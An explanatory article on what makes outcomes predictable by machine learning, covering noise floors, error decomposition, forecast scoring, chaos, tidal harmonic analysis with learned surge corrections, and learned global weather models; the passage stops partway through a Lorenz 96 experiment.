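# Which medical and physical prediction problems suit machine learning

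## What makes an outcome predictable from data

Machine learning builds prediction rules from past examples instead of relying on people to write them. Weather services use it to forecast tomorrow's temperature, seismologists to estimate the odds of an aftershock, and hospitals to identify patients who are likely to fall ill. How well it works varies greatly between problems. Harbour authorities publish tide tables a year or more ahead, but nobody can predict the day a particular fault will rupture. Even a model trained on the health records of millions of people does poorly at predicting which of two similar sixty-year-olds is about to have a heart attack.

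A common rule of thumb is that machine learning suits systems with high predictability and low variability, such as tides, but not the course of one person's disease. An article in The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, draws the same contrast. Its authors note that scientists keep getting better at forecasting orbits, tides and hurricane tracks, but doubt that anyone will ever forecast the exact course of an infectious disease outbreak.

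The rule is partly right, but it is hard to use as it stands because "high predictability" nearly restates the question. "Variability" can also mean at least three things, only one of which limits a forecast.

### Three senses of variability

An outcome can vary widely over time and still be predictable. In some harbours the water rises and falls by several metres twice a day, but forecasters can predict these tides because they follow a pattern visible in past records.

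An outcome that varies widely between individuals can still be predictable. Ten-year-olds differ in height by tens of centimetres, but someone who measured the same children at nine can forecast most of their heights quite closely, because the earlier measurement accounts for nearly all of the spread.

How predictable an outcome is depends on how much it still varies among cases with the same measurements. Among a hundred men with the same age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking history, some will have a heart attack within ten years and most won't, and those four measurements can't distinguish them. This unexplained variability sets the noise floor, which is the error that remains for the best possible model using a given set of measurements. The noise floor can be high even when there are few possible outcomes. A fair coin has only two, but its noise floor is as high as it can be for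 a two-outcome system.

The lowest achievable prediction error depends on what is measured as well as on the system itself. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025), a paper on forecasting how large computing systems will perform, includes the limiting case in which nothing is measured and the lowest achievable squared error equals the variance of the whole population. Each informative measurement explains some of that variance and so lowers the minimum error.

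Medical data usually mix all three senses, and a single figure for "variability" can't separate them. In *To infinity and beyond*, the statistician Stephen Senn (2019) describes a trial in which patients at several centres go through two episodes of treatment, with seven measurements in each. Results can differ between centres, between patients at one centre, between one patient's two episodes, and between measurements within an episode. Large differences between patients make prediction easier when the forecaster already has a record of each patient, but harder when the patient is new.

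### Learned models and mechanistic models

A machine learning model learns the rule relating inputs to outputs from past data. For example, a straight line fitted to the heights of a few thousand parents and their grown children can be used to forecast a newborn's adult height from the parents' heights. The line does not model genes or nutrition. A deep neural network is also fitted to past data, but it has millions of adjustable numbers instead of two.

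A mechanistic model starts from equations for how the system works and uses data only to set a few parameters. Miller, Foti and Fox (2021), in *Breiman's two cultures*, give the standard epidemic model as an example. This model divides a population into susceptible, exposed, infectious and removed people, with equations for how fast people move from each group to the next. Data from an outbreak then determine quantities such as the infection rate.

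Flexible learned models need a lot of data, and the correlations they rely on may vanish in a new setting. Mechanistic models sometimes oversimplify and can be hard to fit to messy measurements. Miller and colleagues favour hybrid models, which combine mechanistic equations or known laws with learned parts. The noise floor is the same for every kind of model, because it is defined by the best possible model of any kind. Knowing the mechanism can help a model get closer to that floor and can suggest what else to measure.

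### Where a forecast's error comes from

For forecasts of a quantity, the expected squared error splits exactly into three parts. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, write the split, for a case with measurements x, in this form:

E[(Y − f̂(x))²] = σ²(x) + (E[f̂(x)] − f\*(x))² + Var(f̂(x))

Here Y is the outcome, f̂(x) is the fitted model's forecast, and f\*(x) is the true average outcome among all cases with measurements x. The right-hand side can be understood by imagining that the model is refitted many times, each time on a new training set of the same size.

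- σ²(x) is the noise, the spread of actual outcomes around their true average. Averaged over all cases, it is the noise floor.
- The squared term is the bias: how far the refitted models, taken together, sit from the true average.
- The last term is the estimation error (statisticians call it variance), the amount by which the forecast jumps about from one training set to another.

In an invented example, men of a certain age and weight have an average blood pressure of 130, with a standard deviation of 12. Models trained on different datasets predict 127 on average, with a standard deviation of 4. The expected squared error is 12² + 3² + 4² = 169, so a typical error is 13 points. Unlimited further records of the same kind would remove the 4² and reduce the typical error to about 12.4. A better form of model would also remove the 3², leaving a typical error of 12 that no model could reduce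 using only age and weight.

More data reduce the estimation error, and a better class of model reduces the bias. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the same division and adds that bias persists even with infinite data if the true rule lies outside the family of models under consideration. In practice the two remedies go together, since a larger dataset lets a modeller use a more flexible model without increasing the estimation error. Neither reduces the noise, so problems with no noise suit machine learning best. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) deals with one such problem, training models to reproduce the energies that a fixed physics calculation assigns to arrangements of atoms. The same arrangement always gets the same energy, so all of the error is reducible in principle.

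Collecting more data can mean adding rows of the same kind, taking a new kind of measurement, or measuring where nobody has looked, and these can affect prediction differently. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small construction in which a hidden on-off switch has no effect on any training case but completely determines the outcome in the case the forecaster cares about. A billion more training cases would leave the forecaster guessing, but one observation from the region containing that case would reveal the outcome. Predicting a drug's effects in children from a trial that enrolled only adults poses a similar problem.

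Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, looked for the causes of prediction errors by interviewing 40 families from an American study that had followed children from birth. Hundreds of researchers had used that study's data to forecast the children's school grades at 15 from 12,942 survey items recorded up to age nine, with poor results. One boy, called Charles in the paper, had a forecast grade average of 3.15 and an actual one of 1.75. During the term in which his grades were measured, he had been attending online school from the basement, where he played video games. His mother moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered. A survey at age nine could not have recorded these events. In other cases, the survey had left out something it could have covered, or had recorded it too coarsely.

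Lundberg and colleagues call this part of the error irreducible. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object that such words need a qualifier, because they hold only for a particular set of information. An outcome that can't be predicted from current survey data may be easy to forecast from future genetic or administrative records, and a poor score doesn't show whether the remaining error comes from chance or missing information. This is surely correct in principle, and Lundberg and colleagues partly concede it by defining their term relative to a fixed task. But their interviews give reason to doubt that better surveys would help much. They did not find a small set of extra questions that would have improved the forecasts much, and no survey can capture events that happen after the last measurement, like the move to the basement.

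It would help to know in advance how accurate predictions can get. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, call this upper limit "predictability" and note that if the best existing model is already near it, further work on models is a waste, even when accuracy is low. When many cases share identical measurements, one can estimate the limit directly from the spread of outcomes within each group of matching cases. This method fails with 12,942 measurements per child, because no two children match. Rosenthal and Sabuncu (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the limits of predictability in medicine*, say that medical AI lacks tools and experiments for finding such limits. They expect bigger models and datasets to bring forecasts up to the limit, and only new kinds of measurement to raise it.

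### How to score a forecast

R² is the share of an outcome's variance that a model explains:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the outcome)

An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The best forecast of school grades reached 0.19. R² depends on the variance of the outcome as well as the size of the errors. If a temperature forecast has a typical error of 2 degrees, its R² is 0.96 in a place where temperature has a standard deviation of 10 degrees over the year, but 0.36 in a tropical town where the standard deviation is 2.5 degrees. More variability over time gives a higher score here, the opposite of what one would expect from the rule of thumb.

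For outcomes that either happen or don't, a common score is AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a model would keep the same score if all its risks were cut in half, even though those risks would be misleading. Detecting this kind of error requires checking calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 of the people it gives a 20% risk will have the outcome. Calibration isn't enough either, because a forecaster who gives everyone the population's average risk is calibrated but doesn't distinguish people at high risk from those at low risk.

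A score also needs to be compared with a baseline, a simple forecast that a more complex model must beat to show that it adds anything. Examples include the long-run average for the date and the guess that tomorrow will be like today. Many impressive scores look less impressive when compared with a good baseline.

The most convincing evidence that an outcome is predictable comes from a prospective test, in which forecasters record their final forecasts before the outcomes occur. Tests on old data can contain errors that are easy to miss. Baygin and colleagues list several, including using the whole dataset to choose the input variables before splitting off a test set, and putting records from one patient on both sides of the split, so that the model is tested on patients it was trained on. Partly because of such errors, Rosenthal and Sabuncu advise scepticism towards medical papers that report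 accuracy far above 90%.

### Chaos and the predictability horizon

A system can have fixed rules and no randomness and still defeat a forecaster. In a chaotic system, two starting states that differ very slightly drift apart at an exponential rate. Weather is the usual example, and the butterfly effect the usual name. No instrument records the starting state exactly, so every forecast begins with some error δ, and after a time t the error has grown to roughly

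δ e^(λt)

where λ is the growth rate. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches the largest size the user can tolerate, Δ. Setting the expression equal to Δ and solving for the time gives the horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues (2012), in *The prediction of future from the past*, derive the formula in this way.

If errors double every two days, which is roughly the pace for large weather systems, they grow at a rate of λ = ln 2 / 2, or about 0.35 per day. A forecast whose starting error is one sixteenth of the tolerable error then lasts four doublings, or eight days. Cutting the starting error to a tenth extends the forecast by ln 10 / 0.35, or about 6.6 days. A second tenfold cut adds only another 6.6 days, so better instruments extend forecasts of chaotic systems slowly.

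The formula holds strictly only while both errors are small, and it overestimates how far ahead the real atmosphere can be predicted. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues ran one of the best global weather models from slightly different starting states, then again with the differences cut to a tenth. This extended the forecast range by at most five days. A likely reason is that errors in small features, such as thunderstorms, double much faster than errors in large ones and then spread to larger scales. No single λ therefore describes the growth, and the fastest-growing errors remain when the starting error is reduced. The paper distinguishes practical predictability, which better data and models can extend, from an intrinsic limit that would remain with a nearly perfect model and measurements.

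How far ahead one can forecast also depends on what one is forecasting. *Predictability in the large*, a physics paper on systems with many time scales, describes the word "predictability" as rather empty until one specifies the feature to forecast and the size of the error. For example, nobody could forecast the turbulence in a harbour for an hour, but the overall water level follows the tides, which are a sum of a few regular cycles.

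A forecaster who has only a record of the past, and no means of carrying a state forward in time, can be limited by the length of that record, a problem that Cecconi and colleagues argue people often mistake for chaos. The simplest way to forecast from a record is to find a past day that closely resembles today and see what followed. The length of record this takes grows as (L/ε)^D, where L is the normal range of each quantity, ε is how close the match must be, and D is the effective number of independently varying quantities. For matches within 5% of the range, a system with D = 3 needs about 20³ = 8,000 daily records, or 22 years. With D = 10 it needs about ten trillion, which would take about twice the age of the universe to collect. These are orders of magnitude, since the formula leaves out a constant factor. In two versions of a toy atmosphere, Cecconi and colleagues found that a hundred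 records were enough for a match within 1% when D was near 3, but ten million were too few when D was near 6.6.

Hosni and Vulpiani (2017), in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, use this arithmetic to argue that enough data will not make theory unnecessary. The argument is strong against forecasting by finding a past match for the whole state, but weaker against learned models in general, because a model may learn a local rule, such as how a patch of air affects its neighbours, that applies everywhere on the map. Each day of records then supplies thousands of examples, and learned weather models do far better than the number of whole-sky matches would suggest.

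### Five properties of a prediction problem

In place of "predictability" and "variability", it is more useful to put five questions to any proposed forecast.

1. How much of the relevant state do the measurements capture? The state is whatever would settle the next step if someone knew it in full. For a tide, a good part of it comes from astronomy. For a fault it includes the stress on rock kilometres underground, and for a patient it includes a great deal that no clinic records. Whatever the measurements miss goes into the noise floor.

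2. How many independent repeats does the record hold? The number of rows is a poor guide. Senn's example has six centres, four patients per centre, two episodes and seven measurements, which makes 336 readings but only 24 patients. Baygin and colleagues give the case of 600 stretches of brain-wave recording from 30 people. For a claim about new people, that is a sample of 30. A long, dense record of a fault between two large earthquakes contains no repeat of the event that matters.

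3. Do the rules stay fixed? A learned model assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes will hold tomorrow. For the Zika virus, the average number of people whom one infected person goes on to infect ranged from 0.5, at which an outbreak dies out, to 6.3, at which it explodes. The Conversation's authors attribute most of that range to real differences in climate, mosquitoes and earlier infections, and little of it to a shortage of data. The error split above is silent about this danger, because it takes for granted that training cases and new cases come from the same source.

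4. How far ahead does the forecast look? The predictability horizon is the span over which a forecast stays better than the long-run average. Chaos shortens it, and so do intervening events like those in Charles's life. Yan and Rahal remark that it is easier to forecast someone's vote at the next election than at the one two elections later, even though the person and the data are the same.

5. Does the user want one event or an average? Suppose each of 10,000 people has a 10% chance of an illness, independently of the others. About 1,000 will fall ill, and the actual count will rarely miss that figure by more than 60. For any one of them the forecast remains 10%, and it can't say who. Averaging cancels the noise that is separate for each person. It doesn't cancel an error that they all share, such as a new epidemic or a risk estimate from the wrong population. Even the 10% depends on which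 group a person is counted in, a difficulty that philosophers call the reference class problem.

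## Tides: a forecast fitted to past records

Tides do well on nearly all five questions. The Moon and Sun drive them, and astronomers can calculate their positions far in advance. The water rises and falls about 700 times a year, so even a short record holds many repeats, and a harbour responds to the same pull in much the same way from one year to the next. In *Spatiotemporal tidal prediction and analysis through physics-informed ML*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Monahan (2025) writes that scientists widely consider tides the most predictable of all geophysical phenomena. Harmonic analysis, the standard forecasting method, dates from the 1860s and in its modern form is a linear regression.

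### The tide as a sum of cosines

The Moon pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far side. The difference stretches the ocean into two bulges, and as the Earth turns, most coasts pass through both and have two high tides a day. The Sun has the same effect, about half as strong. Solar high tides come every 12.00 hours and lunar high tides every 12.42 hours. The lunar interval is longer because the Moon moves along its orbit while the Earth turns, so a harbour needs an extra 50 minutes a day to catch up with it. Changes in the distance of the Moon and Sun, and the tilts of the Earth's axis and the Moon's orbit, add many more cycles, some weeks or years long.

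Each rhythm with its own fixed period is a constituent. Oceanographers label the main lunar one M2 and the main solar one S2, where the 2 stands for twice a day. The full list runs to more than 600, but 37 normally have the greatest effect, and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration predicts tides from those. The formula in NOAA's *What are Harmonic Constituents?* adds them up:

h = H₀ + Σ f H cos[at + (V₀ + u) − K]

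Here h is the height of the water at time t, and H₀ is its average level. For each constituent, a is the speed, which fixes the period. V₀ + u is where the astronomical pull is in its cycle when the forecast starts, and f adjusts the constituent's size slightly from year to year. Astronomy gives a, V₀ + u and f. The amplitude H and the lag K of the local water behind the pull depend on the shape of the coast and the sea floor, and forecasters have to find them from a tide gauge's record.

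An unknown inside a cosine looks awkward to fit, but a little trigonometry removes the difficulty. A cosine of amplitude C and phase φ is the same thing as a mixture of a plain cosine and a plain sine:

C cos(ωt − φ) = A cos(ωt) + B sin(ωt), where A = C cos φ and B = C sin φ

The frequency ω is known from astronomy, so cos(ωt) and sin(ωt) are two columns of known numbers, and A and B are ordinary regression coefficients that can be fitted by least squares. The amplitude is then √(A² + B²), and the ratio of B to A gives the phase.

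With 37 constituents there are 74 such coefficients plus the average level, or 75 unknowns. An hourly gauge gives 8,760 readings a year, about 117 for each unknown. If the weather adds noise of 15 cm, independent from hour to hour, each coefficient has a standard error of 15 × √(2/8,760) cm, or about 2 mm. Together, the errors in all 75 unknowns add less than a millimetre to the typical forecast error. The weather's effects actually last for days, so slow constituents such as the annual one are less certain than this. Still, one year of readings removes nearly all the estimation error.

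### How long the record has to be

The number of readings matters less than the span of time they cover. Suppose that in some harbour the lunar tide has an amplitude of 100 cm and the solar tide 50 cm. When their peaks coincide, the water swings 150 cm either side of its average, and sailors call these spring tides. The solar tide then gains a little on the lunar one with each cycle. When it is half a cycle ahead it partly cancels the lunar tide, and the swing falls to 50 cm, a neap tide. The two are back in step when the solar tide has gained a whole cycle, which takes

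1 / (1/12 − 1/12.4206) ≈ 354.4 hours ≈ 14.8 days

Two days of readings taken around a spring tide look like a single wave of 150 cm. A lunar tide of 150 cm with no solar tide fits them nearly as well as the true combination, a lunar tide of 100 cm and a solar tide of 50 cm. A week later, the wrong split predicts a tide of 150 cm when the actual tide is 50 cm. Forecasters therefore usually use a record at least as long as the beat period of the two constituents, though a shorter record can be enough if it has very little noise.

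The same calculation explains the length of NOAA's records. The lunar constituent that arises from the Moon's changing distance has a period of 12.66 hours and takes 27.6 days to drift through a full cycle relative to M2, and NOAA uses at least 30 days of data. A small solar constituent with a period of 12.016 hours takes a year to drift through a full cycle relative to S2, and NOAA needs a year of data to observe all 37 constituents directly.

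The tilt of the Moon's orbit also produces a much slower cycle of 18.6 years, and few harbour operators want to collect readings for that long before they have a tide table. In *Harmonic Tidal Analyses of Long Time Series*, Foreman and Neufeld used 38 years of hourly readings from Victoria, on Canada's Pacific coast, to test a program that fits more than 500 tidal constituents. They compared forecasts from one 19-year analysis with forecasts from the average of 19 one-year analyses, which relied on theory to correct for the slow cycle. The 19-year analysis gave only slightly better forecasts.

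### Large variation, little of it unexplained

Take a harbour with a single constituent of amplitude 1 m. The variance of a cosine is half the square of its amplitude, here 0.5 m². Weather noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 m adds 0.0225 m². If the regression has recovered the cosine, only the noise remains:

R² = 1 − 0.0225 / 0.5225 ≈ 0.96

Always guessing the average water level would give a typical error of 72 cm, compared with 15 cm for the tide table. Only the 15 cm counts as unexplained variability.

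The 15 cm also stays the same whether the forecast is for tomorrow or ten years away. The formula doesn't use today's water level, so an error in measuring that level can't grow over time, as it would in a forecast of a chaotic system.

### Kelvin's machine, and what physics contributed

Predicting the tide for every hour of a year from 37 constituents requires computing 324,120 cosines. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, introduced harmonic analysis of tides in the 1860s, and in 1872–73 he and his collaborators built a machine to do the adding. In such machines, a rotating crank moves a separate pulley up and down for each constituent. A single wire runs over all the pulleys, so its free end moves by the sum of their motions and drives a pen. An American machine with 37 constituents went into service in 1910 and ran until 1965, when an electronic computer replaced it.

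The gear ratios, which came from astronomy, set the period of each constituent. The length and starting angle of each crank set its constituent's amplitude and phase, which came from the harbour's records. To switch to another harbour, the operator reset the cranks and left the gears unchanged.

Joho the Blog's *Predicting the tides based on purposefully false models* describes the constituents as fictitious suns and moons on perfectly circular orbits, which Kelvin added or adjusted until the total matched the gauge, and draws a very rough analogy with machine learning. The analogy is fair for the amplitudes and phases but misleading for the periods, which astronomy fixes. Tide tables can run years ahead because the periods are fixed. If someone estimated the lunar period from a gauge and got it wrong by one second, the forecast high tide would be 12 minutes out after a year and two hours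 out after ten.

In principle, the equations for shallow water could also supply the amplitudes, given an accurate map of the sea floor, a fine enough grid and the right friction. In practice, these mechanistic models do worse near the coast than a regression on local readings. Monahan reports that modern storm-surge systems add the surge they compute to a harmonic forecast from the gauges, rather than using the tide their own equations produce. Harmonic analysis is a very simple hybrid model, in which known laws determine the inputs and the rest is fitted to data.

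### Where harmonic analysis breaks down

Wind and air pressure also move the sea, and a tide table can't include the effect of a particular storm. The sea rises about 1 cm for each millibar the air pressure falls, and wind can pile up much more water against a coast. The resulting rise is called a storm surge. *StormNet* (Nader, Giaremis and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which only 0.3 to 0.7 m of water separated minor high-tide flooding from severe and destructive floods.

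Surges can also distort the fit, because the regression counts some of the surge as tide. Monahan measured the effect on two years of artificial readings, a tide of about 3 m with 52 surges added. Ordinary harmonic analysis recovered the true tide with an average error of 5.4 cm. A neural network that also received the air pressure reduced the error to 0.9 cm, but a small change to the regression, giving less weight to outlying readings, reduced it to 1.0 cm.

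Rivers cause a worse failure because they change how the water responds to the pull of the Moon and Sun. A river in flood damps the incoming tide, so an amplitude that the regression treats as constant shifts from week to week. Monahan fitted both kinds of model to ten months of 2020 readings from below the weir at Chester, in England, where the tide meets the River Dee, and tested them on the last two months of the year. Harmonic analysis had an R² of −0.32, worse than guessing the average, and the network had 0.92. However, the network had the upstream river level as an input, while the harmonic model had only the Moon and Sun. Monahan says the comparison is not meant as a direct benchmark, and it mostly shows the value of measuring the river.

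Shallow water is easier to deal with. It distorts the tidal wave, but forecasters can calculate the periods of the distortion from the main constituents. M2 produces a constituent with a period of 6.21 hours, half its own, and M2 and S2 together produce one of 6.10 hours. Forecasters add these to the regression as extra columns. This works less well when the depth changes, for instance when a storm moves a sandbank.

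Short or irregular records again make constituents hard to tell apart. Satellites that measure sea height return to the same spot only after days or weeks. Envisat returned every 35 days, in which S2 completes exactly 70 cycles. Every pass therefore measured S2 at the same point in its cycle, and no number of passes could separate it from the average sea level. In a Greenland fjord, Monahan had 23 good passes from a newer satellite over about a year. He fitted a model with five constituents and 11 unknowns, but only the M2 estimate was reliable, even after he pooled data from neighbouring patches of water.

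### Learned models of what the tide table leaves out

The network in these tests builds on the response method, an alternative to harmonic analysis that the oceanographers Walter Munk and David Cartwright developed in the 1960s. The method forecasts the height of the sea as a weighted sum of the astronomical pull at several moments before and after the present. (Astronomers can calculate the future pull.) The inputs need not be periodic, so they can also include wind or river level. But an expert had to specify in advance how the inputs interact. Monahan uses a small three-layer network to find the interactions from the data.

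The most informative test used readings from Money Point, a gauge on the Elizabeth River in Virginia, where minor flooding is common. Monahan fitted the models to one year of data and tested them on the next four.

| Method and inputs | Typical error (cm) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic analysis | 19.1 | 0.65 |
| Network, astronomical inputs only | 19.3 | 0.66 |
| Network, plus air pressure | 17.9 | 0.70 |
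| Network, plus wind | 17.8 | 0.73 |
| Network, plus wind and pressure | 16.3 | 0.79 |
| Network, plus wind, pressure and temperature | 13.6 | 0.84 |

With only astronomical inputs, the network did no better than the regression, and the whole improvement came from the weather readings. A station beside the gauge recorded them during the same hours that the model was predicting, so the 13.6 cm error applies only when the local weather is already known. A real forecast would have to use predicted wind and pressure, and errors in those predictions would carry over. Harmonic analysis has a low R² here mostly because the water level varies so little at Money Point. In the invented harbour above, an error of 19.1 cm would give an R² of 0.93.

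Several groups keep a physics-based model of the sea and train a machine-learning model to correct it. Researchers at the University of São Paulo have done this for Santos, the largest port in Latin America, where cold fronts raise the sea level every 6 to 10 days. *Enhancing Oceanic Variables Forecast in the Santos Channel by Estimating Model Error* (2022) used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the error of the port's physics-based forecasting system. With on-site readings from 2019 to 2021, the correction improved forecasts of sea height and of the current's speed and direction.

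In *Early Detection of Extreme Storm Tide Events Using Multimodal Data Processing*, Barros, Pinto and colleagues (2024) combined many more sources for the same port. Their eleven inputs include local gauge readings, the calculated astronomical tide, two physics-based simulations, wind and satellite images. A separate recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step, processes each input, and a graph network combines the results. The model's two-day forecasts had an average error of 8 cm on data from 2022, which they had kept out of training. The error rose to 15 cm when they withheld the astronomical tide from the trained model, and to 13 cm when they withheld the port's physics-based forecast. Withholding the local wind readings made no difference.

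These removals probably exaggerate how much the inputs matter, since a model trained without the tide from the start might have got some of the same information from other inputs. A bigger problem is that Barros and colleagues, who say they did not set out to benchmark the task, report no error for the physics-based forecast alone or for the tide table plus the latest observed surge. Without those figures to compare with the 8 cm error, it is hard to tell how much the network improves the forecast. There is better evidence that the network copes with broken sensors, which can take days to repair (Arantes 2024, *Model combines physical parameters and machine learning to predict storm tides*). With 40% of the data missing, the error rose only to 12 cm, compared with 21 cm for a version without the part that encodes the time of each reading.

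Nader and colleagues corrected forecasts from ADCIRC, a storm surge model that US federal agencies use, at 16 gauges on the Gulf Coast. They trained a graph network on ADCIRC's errors in eleven hurricanes, used a twelfth for validation, and tested the result on Hurricane Idalia in 2023. The correction cut the typical error by more than 70% for forecasts 48 hours ahead and by more than 50% at 72 hours. These gains are large but come from one storm, and three of the training hurricanes happened after Idalia, so this was not a prospective test. Nader and colleagues also excluded errors beyond three standard deviations, although the largest errors in a hurricane are the ones that matter to people on the coast.

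Kristensen, Matuszak and colleagues (2026) at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute went further in *Flo* and replaced the surge equations altogether. They trained a graph network, which predicts the surge but not the tide, on 16 years of output from a physics-based surge model of the North, Norwegian and Barents Seas. They then ran it over later years with the recorded winds and pressures, and it matched readings from 98 gauges about as accurately as the physics-based model did. They had not expected it to do better, because its training data came from that model and contained no gauge readings. The result suggests that the step from weather to surge is simple enough to learn from a moderate amount of data, and that surges are hard to forecast mostly because the weather is.

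### Whether tides need modern machine learning

Machine learning does not improve the forecast of the astronomical tide at a harbour with a year of good records. The regression already predicts about as well as its inputs allow, and the neural network at Money Point did no better until it had other inputs. Monahan, whose thesis is largely about building such networks, still prefers the older kind of model for long-established gauges and for places where the weather has little effect, because it is compact and its coefficients are easy to interpret. *Interpretable Compound Flood Forecasting with Evidence-Graded Explanations* (2026), which tests neural networks on water levels around Miami, still computes the tide with a least-squares fit of 15 constituents and treats it as known in advance.

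Monahan nevertheless argues that the "tide problem" remains unsolved, and recalls that US funding agencies told Munk in the 1960s that Victorian mathematicians had solved it. The disagreement is largely about what "tide" means. The agencies' view was reasonable if it means the sea's response to the Moon and Sun at an ordinary coastal gauge. If it means the actual height of the water at a particular place and time, it also depends on wind, pressure and rivers, and learned models that include these factors can reduce the error by several centimetres.

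Networks can also be useful when records are short. Tidal currents, which matter to operators of underwater turbines, are less regular than tide heights and expensive to measure. At the site of the world's largest group of tidal turbines, Monahan's network forecast currents better from fewer than 30 days of readings than harmonic analysis did from more than 180. The advantage was smaller across 40 NOAA current stations, where the network's average error was 9.6% lower.

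For surges, the improvement extends only as far ahead as the weather can be forecast. A tide table for a date ten years away is about as accurate as one for next week, but nobody can predict the wind that far ahead.

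## Weather: a chaotic system that learned models forecast well

Forecasts of the wind, rain or temperature on a particular day are useful for a week or two at most. Learned models make these forecasts very well, even though the atmosphere is chaotic, changes from hour to hour and never repeats itself exactly, and so should suit machine learning badly by a simple reading of the rule of thumb. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, report that learned models beat the best physics-based models on a wide range of common measures, with a tiny fraction of the computation.

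### How a learned weather model works

A learned weather model takes in the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment and outputs its state a fixed time later, usually 6 to 24 hours:

x(t + Δt) = NN(x(t))

Here x is the state and NN is a neural network. To forecast further ahead, the forecaster feeds each output back in as the next input, so a ten-day forecast in 6-hour steps takes 40 passes through the network.

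Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used a small version of GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind. This version describes the atmosphere by temperature, wind, humidity and a few other quantities, at 13 heights and at the surface, on a grid of points one degree apart. Each moment takes about 5.4 million numbers to describe. In training, the network receives two recorded states six hours apart, but no equations of motion, and predicts the state that follows. An algorithm then adjusts its 36.7 million parameters to reduce the squared difference between the prediction and the recorded state.

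The recorded states come from a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of past weather. Instruments don't measure the atmosphere at every point of a global grid, so forecasters have to estimate the missing values. For its daily forecasts, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) starts from a short physics-based forecast and adjusts it to fit the latest readings from satellites, weather stations and aircraft, according to its *From observations to forecasts* (2026). A reanalysis applies one fixed version of this procedure to decades of old observations. The usual training set is about 40 years of ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, starting in 1979.

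Where measurements are sparse, the values in ERA5 come more from the physics model than from instruments. Most learned weather models therefore depend on a physics model for both their training data and the starting state of each forecast. ECMWF is testing whether this dependence is necessary with a prototype, AI-DOP, which trains only on observations. It takes the latest 30 hours of observations as input and produces a forecast within minutes. So far it uses a limited subset of the available observations, and ECMWF describes its forecasts for past periods as skilful several days ahead.

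### How good the forecasts are

Weather services usually run an ensemble of perhaps 50 forecasts that start from slightly different states. If 15 of the 50 predict rain in Paris on Friday, the forecast is a 30% chance of rain. Learned ensembles get their variety in other ways. GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, builds each new state by refining random noise, and different noise leads to a different plausible forecast. WeatherNext 2, its successor, puts random perturbations inside the network.

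The usual score for an ensemble is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = (average distance from the members to the outcome) − ½ (average distance between two members)

A lower score is better. If the outcome is 31 degrees and three members forecast 28, 30 and 32, their average distance from the outcome is 1.67 and their average distance from each other is 2.67. The score is the first average minus half the second, or 1.67 − 1.33 = 0.33. Three members that all forecast 30 would score 1. Spreading the members to reflect uncertainty therefore improves the score, but only as far as the outcomes justify, because a wider spread also moves members away from the outcome.

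Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one on temperatures over land in 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's CRPS was 25% better than the physics ensemble's, and that of WeatherGen, the operational form of GenCast, was 17% better. They also corrected the physics ensemble with a simple regression fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019, which improved its CRPS by 14%. The regression alone could therefore have supplied most of WeatherGen's gain and more than half of WeatherNext 2's.

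Learned models' lead over physics models is less secure for wind than for temperature. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four learned ensembles in *Beyond the record*, and all of them beat the physics ensemble on temperature. But two of them, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast, scored nearly 20% worse than the physics ensemble on wind two days ahead.

Forecast centres have begun to rely on learned models. ECMWF runs one, AIFS, in daily operation alongside its physics-based model, IFS. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), an evaluation of learned models on tropical cyclones, reports that ECMWF added an ensemble version of AIFS in 2025. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) announced experimental learned forecasts up to six weeks ahead. Forecasts at that range generally give the odds that a week will be warmer or wetter than normal, not the weather on a given day.

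### Why 10³⁰ years of records were not needed

A 1994 estimate by the meteorologist Van den Dool implied that learned weather forecasting would not work. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren’t the Key to Predicting the Current Case*, an article about El Niño forecasts on the US government's climate site, cites his estimate that it would take about 10³⁰ years to find two weather patterns that matched to within observational error. In the formula (L/ε)^D for the length of record that matching requires, this corresponds to about 25 independently varying quantities (D), if a match means agreement within 5% of the normal range.

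The estimate applies only to forecasting by finding a past match. A network instead learns a rule that holds across the map, so it can apply what it learned from one region to another. GraphCast forecast Dubai's 2024 rainfall well even though it was unprecedented there, probably because the training data included similar storms elsewhere.

This explains how 40 years can be enough to fit a rule, but not why errors grow so slowly when a forecaster applies the rule repeatedly. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the slow growth to the absence of small, fast features, such as thunderstorms, from the training data. The physics model behind ERA5 has a grid spacing of about 31 km, and a step of 6 or 24 hours skips most of a thunderstorm's life. Errors grow rapidly in these features, and therefore in a physics model that represents them. A network trained on coarse data learns only their average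 effect on the larger flow, as part of its rule.

They tested the idea on Lorenz 96, a simplified model of the atmosphere. It has 8 slow variables for the large-scale weather and 256 fast ones for small features, which change about ten times as quickly. Because the model's equations are known exactly, they could control how much of the system the training data included. They trained networks with the same design on either the slow variables alone or both kinds, using time steps 1, 5 or 10 times as long as the numerical solver's.

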